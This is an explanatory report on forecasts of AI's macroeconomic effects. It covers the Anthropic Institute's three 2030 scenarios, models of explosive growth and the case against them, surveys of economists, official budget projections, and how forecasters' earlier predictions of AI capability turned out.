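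Unemployment in the model comes from two frictions. The first is that wages adjust slowly. In a simple equilibrium model, pay for cognitive work would fall until every cognitive worker had a job. Here, pay moves only halfway to that level in a year, and firms lay off the workers they do not want at the current wage. The second friction is the difficulty of changing occupations. The unemployed look for work in both groups, but a software engineer needs time to become an electrician. In normal times, searching outside one's own group is only 17 percent as effective as searching within it, a figure derived from American data on job changes.

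Research is the last part. The economy spends about 4 percent of GDP on it, and the resulting ideas make all workers more productive.

### Three scenarios for 2030

All three scenarios start from the same position in mid-2026, when AI affects 14 percent of the economy's work and people use it in a tenth of that. They differ in these inputs:

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
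| Share of all work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the affected work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is in use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job search outside one's group | 17% | 8% | 4% |

The model then gives these results for the start of 2030:

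| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
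| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario's TFP gain almost equals Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, but it occurs by 2030 rather than over a decade. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also add capital, and in the extreme scenario capital contributes more to GDP growth than TFP does.

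The GDP gains depend almost entirely on the first three inputs. With the productivity gain in logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80), the product of these inputs is 1.2, 5.4 and 24 percent in the three scenarios, and each GDP gain is between 1.3 and 1.6 times that product. The range of GDP gains therefore comes mainly from the choice of inputs, and the model's 44 equations do little to widen or narrow it. Bottlenecks have little influence this early because even the extreme scenario's productivity gain of 123 percent is far from tenfold. Hulten's theorem would put that scenario's TFP gain at about 15 percent instead of 13.

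The starting values come from data, partly on how people use Anthropic's own AI model, Claude, but the values for 2030 are assumptions. For the share of work that AI will affect, the scenarios use the low end, the middle and nearly the high end of the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, the same early-2023 judgements that Acemoglu used. So even the extreme scenario assumes that AI in 2030 can affect only about as much work as people thought the models of 2023 could, given suitable software. Adoption is the fast part of that scenario, rising from 10 to 60 percent of the affected work in three and a half years.

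The effect on wages depends as much on the supply of capital as on the technology. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with capital that responds only a third as strongly to higher rents, and the average wage ended up 9 percent below the path without AI instead of 10 percent above it. With unlimited capital at an unchanged rent, it was 30 percent above. Their baseline response is half of a published long-run estimate, because saving takes decades to build up. It is still more than five years of normal saving would supply, because companies can finance data centres worldwide and build them in a year or two. Both adjustments are sensible, but whether AI raises or lowers the average wage in this scenario still depends on a judgement.

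Whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs depends on another judgement, about how quickly their wages adjust. If their wages adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, their pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI and their unemployment rate would be 2.6 percent. If wages hardly moved, their pay would be 3 percent higher than without AI, but their unemployment rate would be 24 percent. GDP varies much less, from 29 to 37 percent higher than without AI. A finance ministry could therefore use the GDP figures without settling how quickly wages adjust, but a labour ministry would have to settle that before using the unemployment figures.

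In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Cognitive workers' total income is 31 percent lower, but other workers' gains nearly offset that loss. Restoring cognitive workers' income in this scenario would take transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare. A government that relied on taxing wages would have trouble paying for these transfers, since its tax base would hardly have changed.

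Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario. (Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the model, puts it at 10 percent.) Respondents did not forecast GDP themselves, and the result depends heavily on one question, about when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The median answer implied that AI could do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. Cognitive workers asked about their own hours gave a median of 27 percent, which would put AI's reach at about 17 percent of all work, below even the modest scenario.

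### Models in which growth explodes

Output has a ceiling only while some necessary task still needs people. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models without that ceiling. In some, AI lets capital "self-replicate", and in others it lets capital "self-improve".

Replication works through investment. Normally, adding machines without adding workers yields less and less, because there are too few people to run them. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, output grows in proportion to capital, and the growth rate is

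growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

In the Institute's economy without AI, yearly output is about 29 cents per dollar of capital, and capital loses 5 percent of its value a year. Investing a quarter of output therefore gives growth of about 2 percent a year. If self-running machines produced $1.40 a year per dollar of capital, the same rate of investment would give growth of 30 percent. That is the usual threshold for explosive growth, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out that the world economy would then double every two to three years. Growth therefore depends heavily on how cheaply a machine can do a worker's job.

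Some economists think a similar process drove growth in the past. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, describes a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in about 1880, when richer societies stopped having more children. AI workers could restore it, because more output can always buy more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth. Such objections could still make it unlikely.

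The research organisation Epoch AI built these ideas into GATE, an integrated assessment model that combines models of the economy and AI development. Investment buys computing power, computing power automates more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it has automated 50 to 70 percent. In the extreme scenario of the Institute's model, AI also does 30 percent of the work in 2030, and the growth rate is 15.4 percent. The two models' results at that point are closer than their reputations suggest. Their results differ more after that, because growth in GATE funds further automation.

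Self-improvement works through research. In the Institute's model,

growth rate of ideas = constant × research spending / (stock of ideas)^2.86

The exponent reflects evidence that ideas get harder to find. When the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, research must grow by 2.86 percent to maintain the same rate of discovery. But that 1 percent growth in ideas raises output, and with it the research budget, by only about 1 percent, so each round of the loop is weaker than the last.

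Suppose instead that new ideas also improved the AI systems doing the research, so that 1 percent more ideas raised effective research by 3.86 percent. The growth rate would then double every time the stock of ideas doubled. If the first doubling took 20 years, the next would take 10 and the one after that 5, and the stock would become infinite after 40 years. Economists call this a singularity. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) described models that produce one, and Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) obtained explosive acceleration driven by research. No real economy will reach infinity, so in practice such a result means that growth speeds up until something outside the model stops it.

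The Institute's model cannot do this. It fixes research spending as a share of GDP, so a third more GDP leads to only a third more research, and some of that research depends on physical work that AI does not speed up. New ideas also do not improve AI in the model. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues call their estimates of AI's effect on ideas a likely lower bound and say that the assumed inputs already include any gains from AI improving itself. Korinek and Jones each helped write one of the papers on explosive growth, so leaving out this feedback was a modelling choice and not a rejection of the idea. The omission makes a short-run model easier to follow, but it removes the mechanism that many AI researchers consider most important. The evaluation organisation METR has since found signs that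 AI is already speeding up AI research.

Without that loop, growth in the extreme scenario cannot stay so fast for long, because AI in the model can never do more than the 62 percent of work that is cognitive. The 15.4 percent growth comes from a jump in the paper's adoption curves, where AI's share of all work rises from about 17 percent at the start of 2029 to 30 percent a year later. By the same arithmetic that quadruples output in the housing economy, free and unlimited cognitive work would raise output per worker to at most about seven times its level without AI, provided capital kept pace. The paper's projections stop at 2030 largely because the model leaves out robots, which could remove this limit.

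### The case against double-digit growth

In September 2026 the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argued that growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in advanced economies within the next 10 to 15 years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They do not doubt the technology, and say an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. They also accept that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce explosive growth with innocent-looking numbers. Their objection is that such a result needs five assumptions to hold together:

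- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, rather than on personal services, scarce materials or other things that machines cannot fully produce.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to make it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

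They also recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that grows by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years, while one that grows by 16.6 percent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. People who would hesitate to predict a tenfold increase in 15 years may accept a forecast of 16.6 percent annual growth without noticing that the two are equivalent.

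The spending assumption restates the bottleneck argument, and it probably limits growth the most over decades. Over ten years, the speed of automation seems to matter more. Electricity is the usual precedent for slow adoption. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that electricity overtook steam in the United States only in 1920, 38 years after the first commercial power station. Software spreads faster than power lines, but the extreme scenario requires adoption to increase sixfold in less than four years.

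However, a single year of very fast growth does not require all five assumptions. The extreme scenario reaches 15.4 percent growth with almost no contribution from faster research, although Anthropic says AI systems good enough for that scenario would probably have to be improving themselves. Epoch AI's results suggest that partial automation may also be enough, but they do not establish how soon AI will have automated 30 percent of tasks.

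Thinking about the level of GDP rather than its growth rate does not rule out a short burst of growth either. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 40 percent higher at the start of 2030 than in mid-2026. If growth then returned immediately to 2 percent, the economy in mid-2041 would be 1.76 times its 2026 size, which is less than double. Somebody could therefore find a doubling in 15 years plausible and still expect a year or two of growth above 10 percent. Moll and Imas have a stronger case against *sustained* double-digit growth than against double-digit growth ever happening.

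History supports both sides. Tamay Besiroglu, debating the economist Matt Clancy in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, said that growth had sped up greatly with farming and again with industry, and that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. Catch-up growth shows that a country can build factories and power stations that fast. But those countries were copying existing technology and could often buy the machines abroad, so their growth is weaker evidence of how fast the United States could grow. Clancy replied that the further one takes growth models from the conditions they were designed for, the more likely a harmless simplification is to stop being harmless. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps differ more in their starting beliefs than in their views of AI.

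Moll has bet on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho pay $240,000 if American real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. Otherwise, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen pay $60,000. Measuring from the previous peak stops a rebound from a recession from counting. The extreme scenario would narrowly win the bet for MacAskill's side, because its 15.4 percent growth is a logarithmic change, equal to 16.6 percent in ordinary terms, or about 16 percent per person.

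At those odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. The bet shows that Moll thinks the chance is lower, though not necessarily tiny. The odds may also be distorted, because winnings would be worth less in a world that had just become so much richer. The bet is only a loose test of the essay, since growth of 12 percent in 2032 or 20 percent in 2038 would refute the essay but still win Moll his $10,000. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll and describes the disagreement as genuine on both sides.

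### Omissions, reviewers and the missing probabilities

Korinek and colleagues list what they left out of their model. Robots and stronger research feedback would raise growth, while financial crises, political conflict and catastrophic accidents would lower it. The model also has no shortfall in demand. Workers who lose their jobs normally spend less, which puts other people out of work, but in the model a layoff does not affect anyone's sales. This gap is serious in the extreme scenario, where unemployment is 12 percent. Diane Coyle makes a broader criticism in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). She says that economic studies of AI, including this one, concentrate on how much more the economy could produce and seldom address what people would want the extra output for.

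The model also understates how much displacement costs individual workers. In the model, an accountant who finds work as an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the start. In the extreme scenario, that wage is a third higher than it would have been without AI. But Korinek and colleagues themselves cite evidence that displaced workers who find new jobs take pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent.

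Eighteen economists, including Acemoglu, Moll and Tonetti, commented on a draft. Their comments led to changes in the model, such as letting pay in the two groups of occupations diverge. Anthropic also published the criticisms that remain open. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. The model uses an elasticity of 0.5, so when AI helps people with work they keep, half of the gain goes into doing more of that work and half reduces the need for workers. With an elasticity above 1, cheaper programming could create so much demand for software that firms hired more programmers to work with AI. Other reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, or that the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress. Several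 wanted a clearer statement that the model omits the extra demand from building data centres.

Anthropic sells AI, and it says the economic model will inform the policies it proposes. Huxiu reports that Jones took leave from Stanford to become a paid employee of Anthropic from 30 June 2026. It is hard to say which way this would bias the results. High growth figures may attract investors, but a forecast of 18 percent unemployment among office workers encourages regulation. Readers can check for bias because the equations and inputs are public, and anyone can change the main inputs in an online version.

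The paper attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios and says that none can be ruled out. This is honest, but readers will tend to take the middle one as the forecast, particularly after learning that the median American's answers are close to it. The scenarios also change every input together, so more capable AI always comes with more automation, fewer new tasks and harder job searches.

A footnote describes a more worrying combination of the substantial scenario's capable but not extraordinary AI with the extreme scenario's disruption of work and a scarce supply of capital. GDP in 2030 is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the economy's gain, compared with about a third in the extreme scenario. A finance ministry that prepared only for the three named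 scenarios would not have considered a case in which compensating the people who lose would take so much of the gain.

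## What economists and official forecasters expect from AI

The Anthropic Institute gave no probabilities for its three scenarios. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others to estimate the probabilities of a similar set of scenarios and to forecast the American economy in each. Most respondents expected AI to become much more capable by 2030. Yet their median forecast for growth was 2.5 percent a year, barely above the 2.4 percent of the previous five years.

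### The survey

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments on world politics). Respondents took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. Few of the experts contacted took part, and only two of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known economists. Younger and European economists were overrepresented, so Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers.

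Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as a person:

- **Slow:** AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all programming jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

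Economists on average assigned a probability of 39 percent to the slow scenario, 47 percent to the moderate one and 14 percent to the rapid one. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent, and the public gave it 18 percent. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would adopt it.

The table shows the median forecasts, with AI company staff and policy researchers combined as "AI experts". Growth is the yearly average over the five years before the date shown. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

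| Group | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2030, if rapid | Growth to 2050 | Growth to 2050, if rapid | Participation in 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The economists are more optimistic than most government agencies and private forecasters, who typically expect growth of 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. If AI progress is rapid, the economists expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of American wealth in 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023. Wealth in the United States was last that concentrated in the late 1930s. They also expect about 10 million fewer people in the labour force if progress is rapid than if it is slow.

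### Why better AI barely changes the growth forecast

The low probability that economists assign to rapid AI progress explains little of why their growth forecasts are low. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, their median forecast for growth to 2030 would be only 3.3 percent. Doubling the probability from 14 to 28 percent would raise the average forecast by about a tenth of a percentage point. So although AI has advanced a great deal since the survey closed in February 2026, economists who updated only their views on AI capabilities would not change their growth forecasts much.

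Economists most often cited slow adoption as the reason, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Their other answers show how much their forecasts depend on adoption. By 2030, they expect people to use generative AI in 24 percent of working hours if progress is rapid and 8 percent if it is slow, compared with about 3 percent in 2024. They also expect labour productivity to grow 1.2 percentage points a year faster if progress is rapid, which adds up to about 6 percent over five years. Dividing that 6 percent by the extra 16 percent of hours gives a gain of about 37 percent for each hour of AI use.

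That gain is within the range researchers found in experiments with early chatbots and coding tools, but it seems low for systems that surpass people at most tasks. The economists therefore appear to assume that firms will adopt AI slowly and gain little more from it than they did in 2023.

Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for the 2050 forecasts, because economists expect people to use AI in 62 percent of working hours by then if progress is rapid. They forecast that labour productivity will grow faster by then, at 4 percent a year, but that GDP will grow more slowly than productivity because fewer people will work. Some also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and the kinds of bottlenecks that Moll and Imas stress.

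Respondents probably also anchored on past growth. The questionnaire showed them the historical data, and four groups with very different knowledge of AI all gave between 2.4 and 2.5 percent for 2030. Starting from the past is usually sensible. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), output per hour in American business grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2004 and by 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022. So productivity growth was less than two points higher while firms were adopting the internet than it was afterward, and the difference lasted less than a decade.

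But people who base each forecast on that variable's own history can give inconsistent forecasts. GDP growth is roughly labour productivity growth plus labour force growth. The economists' median forecast for productivity growth to 2030 is 2.0 percent. Their median for participation falls from 62.6 to 61.0 percent, which on its own would shrink the labour force by about 0.5 percent a year, while Fortune (2026) reports an official projection of population growth of 0.3 percent a year. These figures imply GDP growth of about 1.8 percent, well below the 2.5 percent the economists gave. The rapid-progress medians have a similar gap.

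The mismatch weakens the finding that economists are more optimistic than official forecasters. It does not prove that any one economist was inconsistent, because medians of separate questions can come from different people and the adult population may grow a little faster than the total. Even a one-line model would have exposed the mismatch, and defenders of simple models cite this kind of check as their main advantage.

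The last possible explanation is that medians do not reflect how extreme the tails are. Suppose growth has an 86 percent chance of being 2.4 percent and a 14 percent chance of being 15.4 percent, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. The median is 2.4 percent but the average is 4.2 percent, and a finance ministry needs the average to estimate its expected revenue. But the economists' beliefs do not have such a long tail. If progress is rapid, their typical range for growth to 2030, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, is 1.2 to 5.5 percent.

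The less likely outcomes they forecast for work are more alarming. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' distributions, they found about a one-in-seven chance that rapid progress would push labour force participation below 45 percent by 2050. Tens of millions of people would then have left the labour force, a risk that the median forecast of 55 percent does not show.

### AI company staff and the published forecasts

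The AI experts surveyed, about half of whom work at AI companies, agree with economists about growth to 2030. The two groups differ mainly on the long-run effects of rapid progress. In that case, the experts expect unemployment of 8 percent in 2050, compared with the economists' 6 percent, and a labour share of 40 percent, compared with 45 percent. These median forecasts are much milder than the public warnings of some company leaders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. However, the survey included only 27 AI company employees, so it is weak evidence of what most people in the industry think.

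The range among published estimates is far wider. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compiled 14 of them, from 0.07 percentage points a year in Acemoglu's draft to 30 percent growth in Epoch AI's GATE model. The compilation shows that many of the forecasts are not independent, so a policymaker who counts how many institutions agree on a number may be counting the same assumption several times. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) study of Europe, which puts the gain at about 0.2 points a year, reused Acemoglu's figures for exposure, profitability and cost savings. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, reused his 23 percent figure for profitability and arrived at 0.15 points. The Bank for International Settlements assumed, partly on the basis of a Goldman Sachs estimate, that AI would add 1.5 points a year to productivity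 growth, and calculated that GDP would be almost 30 percent higher after ten years.

Some entries are model outputs rather than forecasts. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, although the model can produce that figure with reasonable inputs.

Cunningham concluded that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite after separating two reasons economists' growth forecasts might differ. Economists may assign different probabilities to rapid AI progress, or expect different growth if it happens. The middle half of the economists put the probability of rapid progress between about 7 and 20 percent. Since rapid progress adds less than a percentage point to the median growth forecast, that spread changes expected growth by only about a tenth of a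 point. The economists disagree much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to. Published models differ so much because their builders assumed different levels of AI capability, from tools that help with a fifth of tasks to machines that do everything. The survey held capability roughly fixed and still found large disagreement. But respondents could interpret "surpasses people at most tasks" differently, and an economist who assumes people will still do some essential tasks will forecast much less growth than one who does not. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10 percent when they measured the spread of forecasts, so the few respondents who expected explosive growth had less effect on the result.

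### AI in official budget projections

Official forecasters must choose a number because governments need one to write a budget. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) that American growth will average 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. The think tank AEI notes that this includes 0.1 percentage points a year from AI, and that the administration expects total growth of 3.0 percent. The CBO projects that AI will make output 1 percent higher by 2036 than it would otherwise have been, partly offsetting slower workforce growth caused by ageing and lower immigration.

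Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) assumes a larger gain. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts that AI will add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth by the medium term. Jonathan Haskel, whose own estimate for Europe was about 0.3 points, is one of the three people responsible for the forecast.

Even a tenth or two of a point matters to the British budget, which has little room for error. The OBR calculated in 2025 that borrowing in 2030–31 would be about £40 billion higher if productivity growth fell short by 0.5 points a year, and £50 billion lower if growth were 0.5 points higher. In proportion, losing the 0.2 points from AI would cost up to £16 billion. The government is on course to meet its main budget rule, a surplus on day-to-day spending in 2029–30, by £15 billion. The actual loss by then would be smaller, because the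 AI gain builds up over several years, but a modest guess about AI still accounts for a good part of that margin.

The OBR calls the size and timing of AI's effect highly uncertain and puts the chance of meeting the budget rule at only 56 percent. However, it bases the ranges around its growth forecasts on its past errors, assuming that future errors will be similar. The same reliance on history limits the economists' forecasts. If a technology changed the economy more than anything in the OBR's record, growth would fall outside the OBR's range.

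The CBO gives a two-thirds chance that GDP, before adjusting for inflation, will grow by between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year to 2036. If inflation is 2 percent, the top of that range is real growth of about 3 percent, slightly less than economists expect under rapid AI progress.

A range for growth also doesn't show who receives the income. In CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), individual income taxes and payroll taxes raise 14.3 percent of GDP in 2026, out of total revenue of 17.5 percent. Corporate income taxes raise 1.3 percent. Individual income tax also applies to dividends and capital gains, but payroll taxes fall almost entirely on wages. In the economists' forecast for rapid progress, the labour share falls from about 55 percent today to 45 percent in 2050. At today's rates, that would reduce payroll taxes from 5.7 to about 4.6 percent of GDP, a loss nearly as large as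 current corporate tax revenue.

In that forecast the government could probably cope, because GDP in 2050 is 25 percent higher than economists otherwise expect and total wages are higher too. The danger to a budget is a large fall in the labour share without much growth, a combination that appears in the Anthropic Institute's footnote and that no single growth figure can represent.

AI could also make governments pay more interest several years before it brings in any extra tax. The OBR reports that some commentators blame part of the recent rise in government borrowing costs on AI companies competing with governments for savings. A one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would add £16 billion to British borrowing.

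The survey and the official figures differ partly for reasons unrelated to AI. The CBO expects labour force participation of about 62 percent in the late 2040s, while the median economist expects 58.3 percent in 2050. But economists expect 59.2 percent even if AI progress is slow, so roughly three of the four points between the two forecasts must come from something else, such as views about ageing. The CBO builds its projection from the changing make-up of the population, so it is more credible on the part of the gap unrelated to AI.

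Other official economists have used several scenarios. Thornhill's *Who's right about AI* describes a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas whose central forecast was that AI might raise trend growth in GDP per person to 2.1 percent for ten years. The paper also included a scenario in which AI causes human extinction and GDP falls to zero. A budget office could probably do little with that scenario, but including it reminds readers that the central forecast assumes nothing goes badly wrong.

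### What the data show so far

Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found only small effects of AI on jobs and productivity by mid-2026, with some effect on workers early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. American productivity growth has risen, averaging 2.5 percent a year since the start of 2023 according to the San Francisco Fed. But Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

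Carollo and colleagues consider large and lasting productivity effects likely, and think most of the change in the labour market is still to come. Use of AI is growing quickly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues also say that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research, but a discovery adds little to GDP until somebody turns it into a product.

Adoption takes time because firms have to change how they work as well as buy the software. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims has to reorganise its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes, retrain its staff and often run the old process alongside the new one. During that period it pays for more hours without settling more claims, so its measured productivity may fall before it rises. The forecasts in Cunningham's compilation treat the delay differently. Goldman Sachs assumed that productivity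 booms begin about 20 years after a breakthrough, when half of businesses have adopted it, whereas in the Penn Wharton model AI's contribution peaks in 2032. Both could be consistent with AI having very little effect by 2026.

GDP can also be a misleading measure of AI's effects. If somebody asks a free chatbot to draft a will instead of paying a lawyer $200, GDP falls by $200 although the person is better off. Thirteen of the 14 forecasts that Cunningham compiled do not discuss consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay. Statisticians will also underestimate real output if they record an improvement in quality as a price rise. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because the software now includes AI features.

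Building a data centre raises GDP during construction, whether or not the AI it runs ever makes anyone more productive. Spending on imported chips is an exception, because statisticians subtract imports from GDP. Strong GDP figures during a building boom are therefore poor evidence of whether AI works, as are weak productivity figures.

Even perfect measurement could not yet distinguish a small effect from the start of a large one. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth every year in one economy. In another, it adds 0.05 points in the first year, and its contribution doubles every year after that. After three years, output is 0.3 percent higher in the first economy and 0.35 percent higher in the second. No statistical office could detect that difference, and the OBR notes that revised data on working hours have recently changed even the estimates of Britain's past productivity growth.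 In the sixth year, AI adds 0.1 points to growth in the first economy and 1.6 points in the second.

A forecaster could defend either path based on the first three years. Data on how many working hours involve AI, and how much more people produce in those hours, should distinguish the two paths sooner than GDP will. A finance ministry could start tracking both measures now and decide in advance what values would lead it to change its baseline.

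## Predictions of AI capability and how they turned out

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth will take years to check, but many predictions about what AI systems would be able to do can be checked already. The productivity formula and the growth models depend on such predictions because they require assumptions about how much work AI can do and how soon. Since 2022, AI researchers and skilled forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, especially in mathematics. Some company leaders overestimated it, as did people who predicted driverless cars.

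### A forecasting tournament from 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, to learn whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

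The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. One was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. This happened in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6 percent, and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Both groups also underestimated scores on three tests of language models. Across the four questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent.

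A forecaster who gives an event a 2.3 percent chance is not necessarily wrong when it happens, since about one in 43 such events should happen. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. But they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be, because all four had the same underlying cause, rapid progress in language models.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

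Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Taking the median of many people's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but still did not beat extending the trend. A ministry with a long data series should probably extend the trend before it pays for a panel of experts.

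### Famous mathematical problems

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters about AI. In August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked the panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave AI about a 20 percent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2030. Sarma and colleagues report wide disagreement about 2040, with a quarter of the experts putting the chance at 81 percent or more and another quarter at 30 percent or less.

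AI produced two such proofs within 15 months of the survey. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, found by an unreleased model, that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with Anthropic's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed the steps with several checking programs.

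But LEAP's question is still unresolved, because it depends on the Clay institute recognising a solution. According to MathWorld, the institute considers a proof only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The answer for 2027 will therefore be no, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The answer for 2030 can be yes only if a qualifying outlet publishes one of the proofs by the end of 2028.

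Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed this rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave a 2 percent chance for 2027 and 40 percent for 2030. His 2027 forecast will score well, but it would have badly misled a policymaker who read it as the chance that AI would be able to solve such a problem by then. The rule also makes it hard to tell how far the rest of the panel underestimated AI, since some of their doubt may have been about how quickly the Clay institute would act.

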